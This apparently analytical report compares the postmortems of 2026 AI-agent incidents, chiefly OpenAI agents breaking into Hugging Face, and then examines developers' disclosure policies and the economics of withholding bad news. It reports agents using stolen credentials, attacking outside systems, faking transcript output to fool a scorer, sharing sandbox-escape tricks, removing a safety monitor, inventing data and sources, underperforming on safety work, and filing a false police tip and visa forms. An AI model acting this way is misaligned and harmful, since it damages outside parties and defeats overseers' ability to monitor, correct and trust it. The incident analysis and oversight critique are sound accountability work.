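OpenAI also had some control over the text of METR's report. It could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from cases it points out, no redaction removed information important to its conclusions. It also candidly acknowledges that some of its drafting and editing decisions were affected by concern that the report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. The investigators stand by their findings, but investigators who depend on developers for future invitations have a reason to soften their criticism.

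Some readers thought OpenAI got too much credit. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained of "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a neutral party to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR itself wants more access than it received, and thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

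METR could do neither here. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using it as well. The investigators couldn't run resampling experiments like those Anthropic later ran on Mythos 5, so they had to rely heavily on what the agents had written about their own reasons.

Several large questions were also outside the agreed scope:

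- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- how much damage the agents did, and what else they attacked;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its remedies would work.

OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by several rare circumstances, but its own report makes this hard to accept entirely. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems it wasn't supposed to touch. The Decoder also reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

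### What the agents wanted

METR thinks that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to learn how OpenAI would score them. The more common account is that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI says roughly the same, writing that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They set out to deceive this scorer and hoped to find details of it at Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. According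 to METR, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it selected the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate.

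The percentages deserve little weight, but the order of events supports METR. The agents already had the flags, so a search for answers can't fully explain the attack. Some were probably still looking for genuine solutions, because those would have satisfied even the scorer they imagined. Hugging Face's evidence fits both motives. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test.

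The difference affects how a developer could prevent a repeat. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, guarding the answers better could work. But better guarding would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to disguise how they got them.

METR also found that many of the agents knew they were doing wrong. One wrote that its user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

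### The three accounts side by side

The table compares what each party published with the seven points of a complete account. Hugging Face's column is based on the company's notice and the parts of its postmortem that others have quoted.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Actions inside its own systems | Actions at Hugging Face, at other outside services and inside OpenAI | How the agents organised themselves and why they joined |
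| Extent | About 17,600 recovered actions | Code run on 41 Hugging Face workers; four private code repositories copied | About 1,200 agents on the board, 700 in the attack |
| Timeline | 9–13 July | 20 April to late July | 7–13 July, with a brief account of earlier events |
| Cause | Flaws in its processing of datasets | Impossible tasks, persistent models, messages between agents, rewards in training | Impossible tasks and the agents' beliefs about the scorer |
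| Those affected | Owners of five datasets | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, an account holder at an unnamed company | Outside the agreed scope |
| Prior knowledge | None mentioned in the notice | The May sighting, the June alert and the July server failure | The July server failure, as OpenAI described it |
| What will change | Flaws closed, credentials replaced, faster alerts | Tighter isolation, more monitoring, changes to training, rules for escalating incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

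OpenAI's report is the broadest account, and the only source for what the company knew beforehand and how training may have encouraged the behaviour. For example, it describes an agent that copied a hidden reference answer during training and was rewarded for it, which made such cheating more likely. No outsider has checked these findings or OpenAI's claim that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

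Many details match across the accounts. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. In OpenAI's table of events, the agents first extracted information from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on 11 July. The last agent action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July, 2.4 days later. METR's transcripts also show the agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it shut them out.

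### Where they conflict

The most serious conflict is over the accuracy of the agents' transcripts, which they tried to falsify to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR found false results in at least 96 of its transcripts, or about 7%. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript recorded another.

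Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded whatever the agent's machine returned, including results the agent had faked. The faked results would still have misled anyone reading the logs. METR saw only small, obvious tests of the technique, but admits that it might have missed subtler uses. That possibility weakens any investigation that relies on transcripts, including OpenAI's.

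The accounts also differ on how many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks. If the creators are right, models have correctly answered at least 70 tasks that can't be solved as intended, presumably by some other method that OpenAI's scoring wouldn't have detected.

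Other conflicts are small but useful, because they show how far each party's records can be trusted:

- According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered a command that agents ran with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table first confirms that level of control at 11:34. But the table also shows agents sharing instructions for breaking into what seems to be the same machine at 03:32, which fits Hugging Face's time better.
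- OpenAI dates the first entry on the main message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the first message to about 23:00. METR also says that the agent responsible had discovered how to make entries seven hours earlier, so OpenAI may have counted a test as a message.
- At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials. METR mentions two sets and OpenAI fourteen.
- OpenAI's narrative begins on 8 May, when an agent wrote a file to the internal server. Its table records the first such file on 20 April.

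These discrepancies are to be expected when people reconstruct thousands of automated actions from incomplete records, and none suggests deception. Accounts that agreed to the minute would have been more suspicious, because the parties might have copied from one another.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI published neither the prompt that it gave the agents nor the code they wrote. It had a good reason to withhold the code, which might have helped other attackers, but withholding the prompt is harder to excuse. METR reports that OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it used anything else. Without the exact wording, a reader can't tell whether the agents disobeyed an order to stay inside the test environment or never received one.

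OpenAI's account also leaves out almost all of the agents' messages. It quotes one real message, an early and fairly innocent request for a missing file, and makes up another as an illustration. METR prints dozens of messages and excerpts, including some in which agents press others to sacrifice their own chances in the test so that the group can learn more about the scorer. OpenAI describes the cheating and unauthorised collaboration accurately enough, but gives little sense of how deliberate the agents' behaviour looked.

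The largest gap in OpenAI's report is that it doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue in June, or why their discovery of the message board didn't reach the people in charge of the response in July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a problem and who can stop a test, which implies that the existing rules were inadequate. So far, OpenAI has given much less of what Allspaw calls the "second story" about its organisation than about its models.

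METR couldn't fill this gap because OpenAI's conduct was out of scope and METR had little evidence from the relevant days. The period it covered formally began on 26 June, but it saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server, and no messages from the board between those dates. OpenAI assured METR that it wasn't missing any critical steps, but the alert that staff investigated and the agents' takeover of the server both happened in those ten days. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so it may still have the messages.

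At about 01:30 on 12 July, within METR's period, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but doesn't know which. OpenAI's table has no entry for that time. If a person at OpenAI stopped them, someone there may have noticed a problem a week before the company says it did. A routine technical fault is at least as likely, and OpenAI could resolve the question with a brief statement of what stopped the agents.

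### What Hugging Face's evidence added

OpenAI discovered its responsibility by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. While investigating the alert of 19 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account in its records. An admission can be mistaken or incomplete, but the two companies had started investigating separately, so these matches leave little doubt that they were looking at the same incident.

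Hugging Face's notice also limited what OpenAI could plausibly say. Hugging Face published it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so neither company could have adjusted the notice to suit OpenAI's account. If OpenAI had described the intrusion as brief or trivial, Hugging Face could have contradicted it with thousands of recorded actions, some from logs that Hugging Face had recovered from a machine outside both companies.

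This independence weakened after 21 July, when the companies began to share information. METR also took some technical details of the attack from the companies' timelines. A victim also has reason to play down an attack, because it may lose customers. In its first notice, Hugging Face mentioned a "limited set of internal datasets" and "several credentials". OpenAI later listed credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services, code and messaging system. Hugging Face had warned that its assessment was unfinished, so it may not have been playing down the attack, but OpenAI's records made its account more complete.

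Secondary accounts can omit these details again. In a course description, SANS Institute says Hugging Face claimed that the agents took no user data. That is hard to reconcile with the five customer datasets in Hugging Face's postmortem, or with OpenAI's report that an agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

Hugging Face could tell from its logs what happened on its own systems, but not whose model was responsible or what the model was trying to do. It also couldn't use them to confirm anything in OpenAI's account of May and June. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. A small business might not have noticed the attack, but Hugging Face detected it with AI tools. When commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, the company ran an openly available model on its own computers.

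An earlier episode suggests what happens in that case. On 26 May, during unrelated work, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository and run a small program on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. Nobody seems to have raised an alarm, and the episode apparently became public only in OpenAI's August report, 92 days later. By contrast, the public learned that the agents were responsible for the July intrusion eight days after it ended. The May episode was much less serious, though, and OpenAI may have discovered it only in retrospect. Anthropic's test incidents resembled the May episode in that Anthropic found them by searching its own records.

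When no victim has logs that can be used to check a developer's account, an outsider has to examine the developer's own logs. No outside victim has a full record of the agents' attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. According to OpenAI's table of events, an agent read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. METR might have checked that account, but OpenAI's terms excluded the events of May and everything after 13 July.

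## Failures that outsiders found first, and OpenAI's reporting policy

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems and announced it, which left OpenAI little choice but to explain. In other cases from 2026, the people affected noticed nothing, or couldn't tell whose model was responsible, and the developer disclosed the failure late or only after somebody else had. The published postmortems therefore cover only some failures, and these cases give some idea of what they leave out.

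### The takeover of a German wiki

DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents began to fill it with posts in the spring of 2026. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective counted roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki and about 1,000 more on other sites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own.

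The agents had been working on timed tasks that required web searches, and they used the wiki to share answers and links. Some tried to work out the random seeds behind the questions (the starting numbers from which a program generates its "random" choices) so they could predict what would come next. They also shared ways to escape their sandbox, including one that made blocked requests look like traffic to a legitimate Microsoft address. When a moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, backup pages appeared.

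Outsiders could reconstruct all this because a wiki keeps its edit history, including pages that a moderator deletes. Attributing the posts was harder, because about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which many companies rent, and anyone could have chosen some of the agents' 3,700 usernames, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The best clue was a visit on 21 June, the day before the editing stopped, from addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco. The visitor browsed the site as a person would.

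That visit suggests someone at OpenAI had found the posts 75 days before the researchers published. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and kept the matter hidden while it dealt with the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Both accounts could be true if staff found the posts in June and the leaders learned of them later. A spokesperson told reporters that the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation, but this doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing.

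The silence also affects how to read OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI called that incident an "outlier scenario". It was certainly more severe than the wiki episode, but by then the company had seen other agents set up a shared message board on someone else's website and exchange escape methods there. Readers of the August report didn't know this.

Besides the wiki case, outsiders were first to report a recent intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged it only afterwards, according to Reuters in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. On 16 September Reuters also reported, citing two researchers, that OpenAI's agents had targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May. OpenAI's August report had described agents using Hugging Face users' credentials on 26 May, so Reuters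 had found either an earlier episode or an earlier start to the same one.

The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on a US Department of Education website. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* describes the agents responsible only as presumably linked to OpenAI.

### Slow detection and slow telling

A disclosure can be late because the developer didn't notice the failure or because it noticed and didn't tell anyone. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, suggests recording separately when the event happened, when it was detected and when those affected were told. The table adds a fourth date, publication. Dates without a year are in 2026.

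| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Those affected learned of it from the developer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on DSEwiki | From 24 May | Probably by 21 June | Unclear | 4 September, by researchers; 5 September, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents in the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | By early October |
| Google's Gemini test incident | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
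| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, by the police and then Anthropic |
| Anthropic's US visa forms | 19 in August 2025 or August 2026; one in May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay in telling the police came before anyone at Anthropic is known to have noticed the false tip. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near the scene and left the name and contact fields empty. The site's filter marked the message as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic took 72 days to find the submission and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false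 homicide tip*).

The wiki case was the reverse. OpenAI probably found the posts within 28 days, then published nothing for at least 75 days, until others had done so. The Medicare case falls in between. OpenAI took one to three months to learn that its agents had accessed the portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. It then waited 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it found out. Even 10 days is slightly longer than Anthropic's nine, and access to a health insurance portal seems more urgent than a message in a spam folder.

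Google confirmed the Gemini incident about four months after it happened. Nobody outside Google can tell which kind of delay this was without knowing when Google detected the incident. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

How long Anthropic took to notice the visa forms depends on a disputed year. A State Department official dated 19 of the 20 forms to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places both months in 2026, with the single form first. Anthropic failed to notice most of the forms for about 13 months if the earlier date is right, but found them within two months if it is wrong.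 PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* gives its version some support. That article gives no year but lists the 19 forms in August before the one in May, so if the official described events in order, August came first.

Companies' own practices contribute to slow detection. Anthropic had sent a model to randomly selected live websites without closely checking what it did there. OpenAI's alignment research lead, Kai Chen, attributed his company's incidents partly to models improving faster than expected and partly to things OpenAI could "change and improve" internally. A company that monitors its agents poorly will find fewer failures to disclose, and an outsider could mistake this for a good safety record.

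### The developers' reasons

OpenAI attributed its silence about the wiki mainly to how it had classified the event, writing on X that "historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question". It had reported such findings in research publications such as system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face intrusion through an established procedure for security incidents because the intrusion had damaged the security of two companies. It saw the wiki posts as another instance of behaviour it had already described in its research on coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6.

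This is a believable account of how a large company works, and it doesn't require anyone to have decided on a cover-up, but it is a poor reason for saying nothing. Researchers can leave an individual case out of a paper once they have described the type, but DSEwiki's moderator, who had been deleting thousands of strange posts since June, needed to know about this one. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, quoted by The Next Web, wanted AI developers to meet the standards that apply to other high-risk scientific research. On that view, calling misalignment a research question would increase a company's duty to report harm to outsiders.

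OpenAI also argued that nobody had set a standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web replied that the company had signed one, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators. The outlet conceded that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap. Its section on critical safety incidents includes reporting them externally, but an event can embarrass a company and inconvenience people outside it without being critical.

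OpenAI is therefore right that no deadline clearly applied to the wiki. But a company doesn't need an industry standard to write to a moderator, or to publish a page about something its staff have already investigated. OpenAI later accepted part of this criticism. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company also said it had often waited until it had several examples to report together, or a new system card to include them in, so the delay in disclosing a failure depended on when the next publication was due.

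### Failures that only the developer could find

Unlike the wiki posts, which appeared on someone else's website, many failures leave no traces that outsiders could find. OpenAI disclosed one such failure in May 2026, according to *AI News*, a second-hand summary on the community site Skool. The company had reportedly graded the chains of thought of some models by mistake while training them, contrary to its own policy, and had since released those models.

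The policy guards against the danger Ezell and colleagues described, that a model could learn to hide its plans to cheat. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that had learned to hide its plans would also show few signs of it. Still, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed an embarrassing mistake that it could have kept secret indefinitely. The mistake also bears on other postmortems. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident, for example, relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

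Anthropic's report of 9 October on unintended model actions also described failures that outsiders had missed. The company found most of them in a transcript review it had begun in July. It reviewed the cybersecurity tests first, then tests in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. It first looked for incidents as severe as the summer's breaches, found no more, and then searched for milder ones. This order helps explain why the Philadelphia tip surfaced so late, since the model that sent it was meant to be visiting live websites.

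The report describes four types of behaviour, including running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms without permission and getting round restrictions on public data, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

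In one example Anthropic described, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, couldn't use it, found the real form online and submitted that. Hoefer takes this to be the visa case, which seems likely, though Anthropic didn't name the agency. The State Department confirmed that it had received 20 visa forms through its public website and processed none of them because all were incomplete.

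The Philadelphia tip fits less well, because the model hadn't got stuck. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive", but hadn't told it not to submit forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic concluded that the model was only producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. That explanation is plausible and places the fault in the instructions, but it is also another claim about a model's intentions, which Anthropic had recently admitted are hard to establish.

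Outsiders could check the two best-known cases only because the affected organisations spoke publicly. Anthropic withheld the names of everyone involved, at the request of some of them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the police published the Philadelphia case themselves on the morning of 9 October, before Anthropic's report came out. They first learned of it from Anthropic, then found the message in their own records. No affected organisation has confirmed the unnamed cases, so readers must rely on Anthropic's judgement that the effects were "minimal". The White House evidently disagreed, describing the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

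Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. Some of those evaluations were meant to measure how well Claude handles the real web, so the restriction hampers the company's own testing, which makes its report somewhat more credible.

### OpenAI's reporting policy

OpenAI promised a reporting policy on the day it acknowledged the wiki posts and published it eleven days later, on 16 September, as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The voluntary policy covers behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, a definition broad enough to include the wiki posts. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much a case matters, or has not yet fully explained or corrected the behaviour.

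Any employee may flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether to tell the public, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. An employee who disagrees with their decision can take it to senior leadership. The reviewers put each case on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

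| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed target |

The right to flag a case is valuable because it doesn't depend on a manager noticing. It might have helped in June, when OpenAI's responders knew about a message board but the leaders of its incident response did not. However, everyone who decides works for OpenAI, and nobody outside the company sees the cases that the reviewers reject. OpenAI has said that it wants to develop "more objective" criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, implicitly admitting that the current ones leave much to judgement.

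The third track's lack of a deadline is a more serious problem. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone there, and the wiki and Medicare cases probably would have too, since both involved other people's systems. The firm targets therefore apply mainly to failures that stayed inside OpenAI, while the cases in which outsiders most need prompt notice have no deadline. OpenAI has good reason to delay publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness in somebody else's system, but much less reason to delay telling the owner. It could set a short deadline for private notice without setting one for publication. The company may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it hasn't promised to.

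How strict the two existing targets are also depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when reviewers choose a track, a case could wait weeks before its six days begin. A target measured from discovery would leave much less room for delay.

OpenAI says each report will cover what happened, any harm, how the company discovered the behaviour, the scope of its investigation, its interpretation, the open questions and its planned response. This list includes most of the seven points of a complete account, but it omits what the company knew beforehand. Such prior knowledge was the most damaging part of the Hugging Face story, and OpenAI left it out of its first post on GPT-4o. The standing section for open questions is an improvement, because it lets a company publish early without pretending to know the cause.

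### The first six reports

OpenAI published six reports with the policy. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date on which OpenAI discovered each case, so readers can work out the delay before publication.

| What the models did | Discovered | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model inserted unauthorised instructions into its own working summaries | 9 August | 38 |
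| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data | 9 July | 69 |
| A model used an exposed access key without permission, then made up earnings figures | 25 May | 114 |
| Models uploaded files to the public internet so that they could cite them | 25 May | 114 |
| Models exchanged messages through Artifactory, an internal software repository | 25 May | 114 |
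| Agents shared a workbook through public file-hosting sites, although their task allowed only local files | 16 April | 153 |

The first two cases concern summaries that a model writes during a long task and later reads to continue, so their contents can influence its later behaviour. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries in the first case. Some contained instructions to ignore the developer's messages, and one included the words "you do not answer to corporations or governments".

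The fourth case shows both kinds of delay. Models had uploaded files in October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fried and Sabin. OpenAI therefore took about seven months to discover the first upload and almost four more to report it. In one example, a model answering a question about large lakes had calculated the right answer but needed a source, so it put its own file online and cited it. A user who saw the citation would have had no reason to suspect that the model had created the source.

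None of the six would have met the new targets if the time were counted from discovery. The quickest took about 27 business days, more than twice the longer target. It would be unfair to hold OpenAI to a policy that didn't yet exist, but it has promised a large change.

Three of the cases were discovered on 25 May, which suggests that a single review uncovered them. By then OpenAI knew that its models had used somebody else's credentials, put files on the public internet and passed messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. All three behaviours reappeared in the attack on Hugging Face seven weeks later. The Artifactory case is probably the message-board sighting that OpenAI's August report dates to about 26 May.

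Earlier publication might also have helped other developers. Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic might have started sooner if OpenAI had published its May findings in June, though reports of a misused key and some uploaded files would have caused much less alarm than an attack on a well-known company.

*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) points out that all six cases involved unreleased models or training runs. OpenAI cautioned that the six don't indicate how often its models misbehave or reflect the full range or severity of the cases that the policy covers. It hasn't published its criteria for selecting them or the total number of cases it selected from. OpenAI could fix part of this without revealing anything sensitive by regularly publishing how many cases employees flag, how many it discloses and how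 many remain under investigation.

### Later reports and the targets

OpenAI handled the next known test of its policy fairly well. Its 20 October report, on agents that had switched off alerts and removed a safety monitor, came twelve business days after the first incident and ten after the second. It met the twelve-day target even counting from the incidents themselves, and OpenAI published it before it could explain the behaviour, as the policy intends. The report would have missed the six-day target unless OpenAI discovered the incidents some days after they happened. Both incidents occurred in internal jobs and affected no outside party, so they did not test how the policy works when OpenAI has to tell a victim.

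By 9 November OpenAI had also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on work that improves a model's capabilities, according to a post by Alexa Pan on Redwood Research's blog. Without a discovery date, nobody can tell whether this disclosure met either target. Such a pattern may not have an obvious discovery date, because one poor result means little and researchers become confident only after many comparisons. OpenAI could reasonably choose any of several dates. The policy's deadlines are much easier to apply to a single event, such as an agent removing a monitor, than to a model underperforming slightly for months.

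## Why a company publishes bad news or keeps it back

OpenAI published nothing about its agents' takeover of DSEwiki until outsiders had. Yet it volunteered that it had mistakenly graded some models' chains of thought, an error nobody else could have discovered. Economists have studied such choices since about 1980, mostly in companies that sell products or shares. Real companies don't disclose everything, although economists start from an argument that they should disclose even their worst news. The reasons this argument fails help explain what AI developers do.

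### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but he may not lie. If he leaves it blank, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have done better to write "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he gives the true number.

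Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, course slides from Stanford, illustrates it with students whose grades lie evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, other people will assume a silent student has a 2.9, the average of the rest. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, so more of them reveal theirs, and so on down to the lowest grade.

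Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman withholds nothing that matters.

Neither argument requires the seller to be honest by nature or to care about his reputation. Grossman even assumed that buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, because he wanted to test the hardest case. But full disclosure does depend on several premises:

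1. Outsiders know that the company has the information.
2. The company can't lie, usually because outsiders can cheaply check what it says.
3. Disclosure costs the company nothing.
4. Outsiders know what to ask and can absorb all the answers.
5. Outsiders assume the worst when the company is silent, and act on that assumption.
6. The company wants these outsiders to think as well of it as possible.

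Grossman concluded that the law doesn't need to require disclosure when disclosure is free. He asked readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", because the argument no longer holds once disclosure has a cost.

### When outsiders don't know what the company knows

Milgrom acknowledged that he had made the buyer's position unusually strong. The buyer in his model can verify each fact and also the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, which real buyers can rarely do.

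Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. One answer, which Smith's slides set out, is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and seem to know nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example in which a seller tests a product and the test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test.

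A simple case shows how much bad news a company can hide this way. Suppose the news has a value between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The company has learned the value with probability p, and outsiders know p. The company discloses news above some threshold t and keeps back the rest.

- With probability 1 − p, the company knows nothing. Outsiders would then expect the average value, 1/2.
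- With probability p × t, the company has news below t and keeps it back. News in that range has an average value of t/2.
- Outsiders who hear nothing can't tell these cases apart, so they take a weighted average: [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].
- A company whose news is worth exactly t does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this average must equal t.

Rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p.

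| Chance that the company is informed (p) | Threshold (t) | Chance that it has news and keeps it back | Chance that a silent company is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

When p is 0.5, the company can keep back the worst 41% of possible news, because most silent companies know nothing. When p is 0.99, nine out of ten silent companies are hiding something, so outsiders think badly of silence and the company keeps back only the worst 9%. As p approaches 1, that share falls to zero, which is Grossman's result of full disclosure.

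Thorough monitoring should therefore increase disclosure, provided outsiders know about it. It makes ignorance a less believable explanation for silence, so a company with moderately bad news is better off publishing it. But cutting the chance of ignorance from 10% to 1% still leaves the threshold at more than a third of its previous level. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the total amount of concealment hardly changes, because the company has more news to hide but hides a smaller share of it.

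Monitoring that outsiders don't know about has the opposite effect. Suppose a company raises p to 0.99 while outsiders still believe it is 0.5. They keep treating its silence leniently, so the threshold stays at 0.41, and the company now hides information about 41% of the time instead of 21%. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the threshold falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a company has received information. An auditor who confirmed what a developer's monitoring covers might therefore increase disclosure without examining any particular incident.

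Outsiders can sometimes work out afterwards that a company was withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe a case in which investors learn some bad news for themselves, and managers then release information they must already have had, showing that things aren't as bad as investors feared. A quick reply can also suggest that a company already knew. OpenAI identified the agents on DSEwiki as its own one day after researchers published their findings, which fits the other evidence that its staff had found the posts in June.

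### When disclosure is costly

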